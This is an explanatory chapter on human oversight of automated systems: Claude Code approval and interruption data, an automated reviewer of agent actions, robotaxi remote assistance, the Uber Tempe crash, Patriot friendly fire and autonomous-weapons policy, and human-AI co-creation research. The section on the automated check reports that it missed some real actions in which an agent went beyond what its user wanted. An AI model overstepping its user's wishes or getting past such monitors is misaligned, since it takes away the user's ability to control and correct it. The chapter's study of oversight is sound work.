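Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of Claude Code, which by default asked before each action, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20 per cent of sessions with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

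Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, users move from in-the-loop review to on-the-loop monitoring as they gain experience.

The rise in interruptions is evidence against simple neglect, since people who had stopped watching would interrupt less. But it has other possible causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushed beginners towards approving each step. Users who approve each step also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next command. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

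Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14 per cent, users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they do so to add context or correct the agent in only about 3 per cent of turns.

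Fewer interruptions would not prove neglect either. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have had less to correct.

Data from other companies' agents are just as ambiguous. A person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. People may be shifting to monitoring because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. They could also be paying less attention to the tasks they find hardest to follow.

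Many experienced users probably do watch, at least some of the time. To know whether they watch well enough, researchers would have to count the harmful actions users could have stopped and how many they did stop. The experiment with 1,053 testers measured this for approval prompts, but Anthropic's usage data do not include these counts for interruptions.

The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its pauses it offered a choice between approaches, in 13 per cent it asked about a vague request, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval for an action. When a pause is well timed, the user doesn't have to notice the problem, because the work stops before any harm happens. Pauses don't help when the agent is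 confident but wrong, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, rather than require approval of every action. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The time condition supports the conclusion for actions that people can undo, but supports requiring approval for some actions that they can't.

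### An automated check as first reviewer

An automated check, like the one in the tester experiment, can handle most approvals. A separate AI model reviews actions before they run, allowing the safe ones and blocking the risky ones. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. In Claude Code, manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so people mainly handle the exceptions.

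According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the check began as an optional preview. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

When the check blocks an action, the monitor does not have to react in time, because nothing has happened yet. But the monitor is still the last protection against actions the check wrongly allows, and has no more time to stop them than before. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

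The check also lets people neglect an agent for longer. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished code in the morning. Nobody is on the loop overnight, so the hotel's time condition fails for any action that does lasting harm before morning. When the engineers review the code, they are in the loop for the code but not for anything else the agents did overnight.

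Exceptions can be infrequent. At Gusto, a payroll company, the check blocked something in about 10 per cent of sessions. In the rest, users had no blocked actions to deal with, which is pleasant but gives them little practice.

### The time it takes to manage agents

Agents at Anthropic produce more than people can follow. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They describe human attention as the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents in the sessions Wilmers and colleagues studied spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time waiting for a person.

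Employees responded with what the report calls "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent of employees' interactive Claude sessions. The figure counts sessions, so it does not show how much of their working time staff spend managing agents. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that infrastructure staff had the highest share, at 29 per cent.

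Hochstein also gives the report's estimates of how long it would take, reading 250 words a minute, to get through everything a person's agents write in a week.

| Staff | Reading time | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

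An engineer who spent a 40-hour week doing nothing but reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. Much of it may be routine and not need reading, but the engineer has to rely on summaries, tests and alerts to find the parts that do.

Anthropic is unusual in having built its work around its own product, so these figures may not apply elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the waiting time is a problem. Hochstein observes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits overnight for an answer may do little harm, and it is safer than one that guesses.

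Monitoring has a more serious problem when every request sounds equally urgent, because the monitor can't deal first with the problem that will cause permanent harm soonest. One engineer compared the agents to children who sound as worried about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to older research on automation, which held that a machine needs some model of what people are doing to judge when to interrupt them. Some staff have set up an agent to rank the other agents' requests, but someone then has to check the ranking.

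## Watching over driverless cars and weapons

A person who supervises a car from the driver's seat may have only seconds to prevent a crash. Waymo has removed this supervisor from its driverless taxis in American cities. The cars drive themselves and request advice from remote staff when the software is uncertain. This works if the car detects that it needs help, can wait without causing harm and receives the right answer, but incidents in 2025 and 2026 suggest that each of these conditions can fail. People who supervise weapons can have just as little time to act. Opinions differ on whether a person must judge each target or can judge in advance by limiting what the weapon may attack, where and for how long.

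### The operator in the driver's seat

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which is the source of the timings below.

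| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian, but it never identified her as one or predicted her path |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a crash was imminent, too late for it to avoid one |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

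Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe. It relied on the operator instead, who by then had no realistic chance of reacting in time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop from 45 mph, the car's earlier speed, in about 60 metres. The car was roughly 110 metres away when the system first detected the pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it was about 20 metres away, less than it would travel before the driver's foot reached the brake. The operator therefore had to notice the pedestrian without help from the system. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

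The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and called it a typical effect of "automation complacency". Misplaced trust in a car that usually drove without trouble is the more likely explanation, because the operator was glancing away throughout a 19-minute trip, which was too short for Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention to apply. But Uber had removed most of the protection against a lapse. It had cut the crew from two operators to one, it rarely used its recordings to check whether operators were watching the road, and it switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator,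 began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available again.

Ordinary drivers now do a similar job. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" still requires constant human supervision, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* notes. Engineers class such systems as Level 2. At Level 3, the driver may look away in certain conditions but must take over when the car asks. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, which means that, in certain areas or conditions, the car must handle failures and stop safely by itself.

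In 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, linked at least 13 fatal crashes to drivers' misuse of Autopilot, an older Tesla system. It found that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak. Many newer cars have a camera that warns drivers who look away. This would catch a driver glancing at a phone, but could miss one who faces the road while thinking about something else.

### A car that asks for advice

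In remote assistance, a person elsewhere responds to the car's requests for help while the car stays in control. Staff at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, can advise a truck about an unusual road closure but cannot steer or brake it, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Tesla, by contrast, lets its staff drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph.

Waymo's staff wait for requests from any car in the fleet instead of watching a particular one. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, and can use or reject the answer. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean, while others call for a path round an obstacle. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that answers arrive within seconds on average, and that the car has usually resolved the question by then. Waymo's closest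 equivalent to remote driving is a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. In February 2026 the company said it had used this tool only in training.

Driverless cars have to avoid collisions without help from remote staff. When a Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the car braked by itself. According to the NTSB, a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This is looser supervision than human-on-the-loop monitoring, because nobody is watching for mistakes that the car does not report.

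In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. The real workload is lower, since some cars will be parked or charging, but Waymo keeps the exact ratio confidential. By the fan-out formula, one person could serve 43 cars if each ran on its own for 21 minutes and then needed half a minute of help, as long as no two needed help at once. Outsiders cannot tell how close Waymo is to that limit. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help.

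A car that can stop safely gives its adviser much more time to answer. In Tempe, the car kept moving towards the pedestrian while the system relied on the operator to act. If a car instead pulls over when it needs advice, it is no longer moving towards the danger, and an answer that takes 30 seconds delays the passenger by 30 seconds. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

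For the same reason, a slow connection matters less for advice than for remote driving. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, where a signal typically takes 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 from its American centres. Markey's report treats this as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a car waiting at the kerb. It matters more if the car is still moving or cannot reach a safe place without advice.

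### When asking or stopping goes wrong

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog delayed some replies. The fan-out formula fails in a blackout because many cars need help at the same time.

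The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of the emergency services. They blocked firefighters on their way to two fires and delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, so stopping was unsafe for the waiting patient even if it protected the passengers.

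Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), thought this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that staff might need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but partly by giving the cars more autonomy.

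Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the blackout showed a need to regulate remote assistance. California has since adopted standards for remote staff. The California DMV announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, along with rules for keeping driverless cars out of emergency zones.

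Remote staff sometimes give a driverless car the wrong answer after it has stopped correctly. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one such case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake was not limited to driverless cars and their remote staff.

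Companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and its report rightly says that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. A car can reject advice that conflicts with what its sensors detect, such as a path through a cyclist. But it requests help when it cannot interpret what they detect, which is when it is least able to recognise a wrong answer. The agent was in Michigan, so the incident is not evidence against using staff abroad. Remote staff were not necessarily to blame for every such incident. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled its cars for a software update in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses.

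A car may also fail to detect that it needs help. Earlier in 2026 Waymo suspended freeway trips and recalled 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It began restoring the trips in late July, but three of its cars then entered another active closure, and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California barred driverless Waymos from freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it will not request help with the closure, so staff who wait for requests get no chance to intervene.

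Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in all its markets. It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, the same arrangement Uber used in Tempe.

Waymo's crash record is nonetheless good. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) gives the company's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or worse, than comparable human drivers. This is good evidence that the cars can avoid most crashes without anyone watching them. But the figures don't count the times a car delays an ambulance, or passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

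### Weapons and the Patriot shootings

Missile defence often has people on the loop rather than in it, because an incoming missile may be seconds away and several may arrive together. The Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can work either way. In semi-automatic mode a person gives the order to fire, and in automatic mode the computer fires unless the operator stops it.

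During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. In March, a US battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado had not responded to the battery's electronic request for identification, and the army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

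In April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery's screens showed an incoming missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. People were on the loop this time and did not stop the computer's mistake, whereas in the first case a person in the loop had approved one.

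The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That suited the heavy missile attacks the system was designed for. But in the 2003 Iraq war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone eventually. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. This would help only if operators also had the time and information to tell a friendly aircraft from a missile.

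### What US policy requires

US policy permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, does not require a person to approve each target, but it requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must normally review autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against very fast or very large attacks are exempt from this review.

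American officials have said in UN talks that "appropriate" is a flexible term. They said human judgment can be about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not mean manual control of each shot. A captain who turns on a ship's automatic defences because an attack is likely exercises this kind of judgment. No human is in the loop for the shots that follow, and the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to have a human on the loop either.

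The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) grants that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means either, but favours updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them. The definition affects which weapons need senior review. Suppose an operator sends a drone into a valley to destroy any tanks it finds. The drone is only semi-autonomous, and may not need the review, if the operator counts as having selected the tanks as a group, but it is autonomous and probably does need the review if the drone counts as selecting each tank.

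In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that would make the requirement more specific. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. The draft would forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but not its use in nuclear targeting. Otherwise it largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would require something close to human-on-the-loop supervision, not human approval of every target. The ability to stop an attack would be of little use if the operator had less time than the Patriot crew had.

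The Pentagon wants to build these weapons faster. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that plans for a commander to be named by 7 January and sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. A new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly. Unless the number of operators grows as fast, each operator will have more systems to watch.

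Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2023 governments asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few countries can block a text that most others want. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution to hold more consultations, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

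### The dispute over AI-assisted targeting

Militaries also use AI systems that suggest targets but do not fire. If a person must approve each strike, the arrangement is human-in-the-loop, so the dispute is about whether that approval is a real check on the system.

A congressional hearing took up the question on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Their warning is about what may happen and does not establish that anyone approved a particular strike without checking it.

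The same distinction applies to a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, earlier in the year. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The strike is a fact, but the developer's view is an outside interpretation that cannot show whether AI helped select the school or what the people who approved the strike knew. To settle that, investigators would need the targeting records and the evidence that reviewers saw. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what Congress should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

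To illustrate the concern about speed, suppose three officers each work ten hours a day and need 20 minutes to check a target properly. Together they can check 90 targets a day. If the software suggests 900, they have two minutes for each, and will have to approve many without a proper check or leave most unused. A rule that a human must approve every strike would not prevent officers from approving targets they hadn't properly checked.

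One answer is for people to exercise judgment earlier. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed limits on the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, and on the area, duration and scale of its use. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under such limits, a captain might let a ship's defences fire by themselves only at objects approaching faster than any aircraft, within five kilometres, for the next hour.

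The Tornado shooting gives some support to both sides. The crew had a minute to decide and approved the mistaken shot, so human approval did not prevent it. But the British inquiry also criticised the computer's rules for recognising radar-homing missiles as too broad for the threat Iraq posed, because they covered weapons from around the world. People could have tightened those rules before the war, when they had more time. Still, limits on what a system may fire at work only if it can recognise those targets. A rule to fire only at missiles would not have saved the Tornado, because the computer had classified it as one.

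Limits are also harder to write for a crowded street than for the open sea. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but opposes them in close ground combat. Someone at a window might be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot, and limits on area or time don't help distinguish the two.

Ramos's experience shows that people misjudge such situations too. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised it to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion. The platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the evidence, as long as a person still made the decision.

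How much people can reasonably rely on earlier judgment depends on who sets the pace. A ship's crew must respond before an incoming missile hits, so they have to do most of their thinking beforehand. Officers reviewing a list of buildings to bomb next week usually have no such deadline. If they get two minutes for each building, that is mostly because their commanders want to use as many of the software's suggestions as possible, and the commanders could allow more time by attacking fewer buildings.

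## Co-creation: how person and AI build one product by turns

In co-creation, each change the person or the AI makes to a shared draft affects what the other does next, and sometimes what the person wants. The AI has to judge when to act, ask or wait, and a rule from 1999 describes how it could decide. In one large experiment, people usually preferred work they had made with an agent to work the agent had made alone, although the agent often ignored messages or lost track of the work. Critics object that current systems mostly follow instructions. Developers have since trained models to take more initiative, but much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated users.

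### The co-creation cycle

The receptionist who must write a letter to a couple about their ruined wedding party cannot fully describe it in advance. The work repeats a cycle of five steps.

1. The receptionist starts with a partly formed goal, which is to apologise and explain the refund.
2. The receptionist and the AI share a draft that both can change.
3. One side contributes. The AI writes that the hotel will refund 40 per cent of the bill because the band cancelled.
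4. The other side responds, and the response changes the next step. The receptionist sees that the sentence sounds like an excuse, keeps the figure and deletes the reason. The AI then takes the band out of the rest of the letter.
5. The goal itself changes. The receptionist decides that the letter should explain nothing and should offer the couple an anniversary dinner instead, and the cycle starts again.

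A reviewer who approves a finished output checks it against an existing standard. For example, a refund of 180 euros is an error if it doesn't match the booking. In co-creation, the person works out part of the standard along the way, so even rejected text can be useful. The rejected sentence about the band showed the receptionist what the letter should avoid.

As Davis points out, a final product cannot show how the two sides adapted to each other. The same finished letter could have come from a single prompt and a quick approval, so researchers who study co-creation need a record of the process.

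Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, divide co-creation into six stages: perceiving the task, thinking, expressing ideas, collaborating, building and testing. People have most influence at the start, when they state what they want, and at the end, when they judge the result. In the middle, the person and the AI negotiate who leads.

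### When to act, ask or wait

In a "mixed-initiative" system, either the person or the computer can start the next step. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz explained how a computer could decide whether to do so, using a Microsoft research system called LookOut as an example. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the person wanted one, or do nothing. LookOut had learned to estimate this probability from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

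The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. If *p* is the probability that the person wants the action, then

*expected value of acting = p × value if wanted + (1 − p) × value if unwanted*

The same formula gives the expected values of asking and waiting. Suppose the receptionist has just rewritten the opening of the wedding letter, and the AI could reword the next paragraph to match. On a scale from 0 to 1, the outcomes might have these values.

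| What the AI does | Receptionist wants the change | Receptionist doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the paragraph | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Asks first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Waits | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the AI could only act or wait, it would compare what it might gain with what it might lose. A wanted change gains 0.6 over waiting, and an unwanted one loses 0.8. The AI should act when *p* is above the point at which these balance:

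*threshold = loss / (loss + gain) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57 per cent*

If the AI can also ask, then with these values it should wait when *p* is below 29 per cent, ask when it is between 29 and 86 per cent, and act above that. At 50 per cent, for instance, asking is worth 0.85, waiting 0.70 and acting 0.60.

The thresholds depend on the situation. Suppose the receptionist is concentrating, so that a needless question is worth only 0.5 instead of 0.8. The range for asking then shrinks to between 50 and 75 per cent. If the value of a needless question falls below about 0.33, the AI should never ask, however uncertain it is.

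Horvitz also considered when LookOut should offer help and how precise that help should be. The longer an email was, the longer people took before they wanted help with the calendar, up to a point, so LookOut could delay its offer to suit the message's length. If it could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

The rule is harder to apply to a letter than to a calendar. LookOut had one main goal to detect, but a co-writer could change a letter in hundreds of ways, and nobody has measured how much the receptionist would value each change. The rule is still useful because designers who apply it have to consider the harm of a bad interruption as well as the benefit of a good one.

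### Agreeing on a plan

Both sides also need to know what they have agreed, what the other is doing and who may overrule whom. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), helps them agree by giving the user and the agent a shared plan. The agent can browse the web, run code and handle files. If a request is unclear, the agent first asks a question. It then lists its intended steps in plain language. The user can edit the list or ask for changes, and the agent starts only when the user accepts the plan.

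For example, someone who asks the agent to buy a laptop charger might get a plan that begins with a search on Amazon. If they know that only the manufacturer sells the official charger, they can change that step before the agent wastes time on it.

Either side can interrupt once the work has started. The user can pause the agent, take over its browser and then hand it back. The agent can pass a step to the user if it gets stuck, for instance on a CAPTCHA. If the plan stops working, the agent proposes a new one and again waits for approval.

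The system combines all three arrangements, although Mozannar and colleagues call it "human-in-the-loop". The user and the agent co-create the plan. The user is in the loop when accepting the plan or approving an irreversible action, and on the loop while watching the agent carry out the plan.

The researchers tested the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The agent completed 30.3 per cent by itself. When they added a simulated user, another model with access to a human-written plan for each task, the rate rose to 51.9 per cent. The agent asked this user for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. A simulated user with a stronger model but no extra information raised the rate to 42.6 per cent.

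These gains don't all come from collaboration. Whenever the agent failed to give a final answer, the simulated user gave one instead. This happened in 18 per cent of tasks with the better-informed user. The simulated user also had a written solution, which few real users have.

In a study of 12 people, participants often edited the shared plan to add their own preferences, but three were disappointed that the agent did not incorporate their changes. One said that the agent seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Five wanted more clarifying questions, for example about their budget before the agent recommended a restaurant. Three found it excessive to have to approve a change to the plan that they had just requested. Horvitz's rule accounts for the last two complaints. Asking about the budget was worth the interruption because the agent had little information about it, but asking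 for approval was not, because the request already showed what the person wanted.

### Seeing what the other side is doing

When a person and an AI change the work at the same time, they need more than an agreed plan. In *Collaborative Gym* (2024), Shao, Samuel and colleagues built an environment where neither side has to wait for the other to finish. The person and the agent share some things, such as a text editor, and keep others private, such as a search window. The software notifies the agent when the shared work or the agent's private view changes, when a message arrives, or when nothing has happened for a while. The agent can then work on the task, send a message or wait, which is similar to LookOut's three options.

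In the main experiment, 99 people worked with an agent that used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Over 150 sessions, they planned trips, analysed tables of data or wrote the "related work" section of a research paper, which summarises earlier studies. They then compared the joint result with one the agent had produced alone. The researchers also measured how evenly the person and the agent shared the initiative, by counting the messages in which each directed the work or established a shared understanding. An even split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.88, and a session led by only one side scores 0.

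| Task | Joint result preferred | Satisfaction with the process (1 to 5) | Balance of initiative (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 3.78 | 0.88 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 4.06 | 0.74 |
| Related work | 66% | 3.06 | 0.63 |

People may have favoured results they had helped to make. Also, the comparison was with the agent alone, so it does not show whether the agent improved on what the person could have done without it.

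People were most satisfied with data analysis, where the agent wrote and ran most of the code while they mainly thought of new questions, so a more balanced split of the work did not always make people happier. In the related-work task, people often knew the field and had firm views on how to organise the papers, so they had to instruct the agent step by step. They also made more of the changes themselves. Across the three tasks, 21 to 32 per cent of people's actions were direct changes to the work, and the rest were messages or waiting.

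Shao and colleagues also compared this free timing with a version in which the person and the agent had to alternate. They recruited professional travel planners and data analysts, used the same agent in both versions and made 20 comparisons for each task. In both tasks, 70 per cent preferred the free version. Average satisfaction for travel planning was 3.95 with free timing and 3.55 with alternation; for data analysis it was 4.25 and 3.55. The sample is small, but the results suggest that turns in co-creation need not be strict. A co-writer may want to make three changes in a row, or start correcting a paragraph while the AI is still writing the next one.

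### Deciding who may overrule whom

In Collaborative Gym, both sides could change the shared text. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, chose a stricter rule for their team document editor. Its agents can reply only in comments, so a person has to make every change to the text. Writers can call on an agent by tagging it in a comment, or give it a task that runs automatically, for example whenever someone saves the document or after everyone has gone offline. Everyone on the team can see and edit all the agents and their tasks.

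The researchers had a social reason for this rule. Among human co-writers, changing someone's sentence can come across as criticism, and people often feel that a section belongs to whoever wrote it. An agent that rewrote paragraphs unasked could upset a whole team.

Thirty people in 14 teams used the editor for a week. They fitted the agents into their existing habits of authorship and control instead of treating them as team members. They saw an agent's profile as belonging to the person who wrote it, but the finished agent and its comments as shared resources. The editor's design may have discouraged people from seeing agents as team members, because an agent that can only leave comments looks less like a co-author than one that can write in the document.

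Authority can also vary within a single piece of work. Zhang and colleagues distinguish who holds it, whether it can shift as the work goes on, and whether it covers broad goals or small details. The receptionist might let the AI choose individual words but keep the decision about whether to mention the refund. If the AI doesn't know about this division, it may change that decision while trying to improve the wording.

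### Repairing misunderstandings

In the 150 Collaborative Gym sessions with real people, Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65 per cent and failures to keep track of the situation in 40 per cent. Some agents finished work without telling the person, or summarised it poorly. Others repeated questions that the person had already answered. One agent kept hitting the same errors in its code but didn't ask for help or use the person's suggestions.

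To repair a misunderstanding, the person or the AI has to notice it, find where it began, correct everything that depends on it, and make the correction last. Suppose an AI drafting for a hotel receptionist writes that the hotel will refund a couple's deposit, when the receptionist meant 40 per cent of their whole bill. The AI needs to change that sentence and the total in the last paragraph. It must also keep the correction in later drafts. If it treats each message as a separate request, it is likely to bring back the deposit two drafts later.

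Some people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there, which would keep the correct early work and redo only what came after the mistake. LookOut instead kept its mistakes from causing much trouble. Even a wrong guess usually opened the calendar near the right place. If the user ignored a question, it disappeared, and it did so sooner when the user was less likely to want help.

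In Collaborative Gym, people did much of the work of fixing problems. Every session with a real person produced a result because the person made sure the task got done. Sessions with simulated users often ran out of steps before finishing, mostly because the agents ignored messages, which led to repeated messages and work. So even when a task is completed, the person may have had to put in a lot of effort.

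### The objection that AI mostly obeys

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 134 papers on co-creation published up to August 2024 at leading human-computer interaction conferences. The papers described 106 systems in enough detail to classify, and the reviewers sorted these by how the AI took part.

| Pattern | Systems |
|---|---|
| Reactive: responds to what the user does | 34 |
| Co-operative: works alongside the user | 33 |
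| Passive: acts only when the user calls on it | 18 |
| Semi-active: starts something under certain conditions | 12 |
| Proactive: takes independent initiative | 9 |

The categories are not entirely reliable, because elsewhere the review uses "passive" for AI that subtly influences people and "semi-active" for AI that helps on request. The clearest finding is that fewer than one system in ten took independent initiative, even though researchers in the field often describe AI as a partner.

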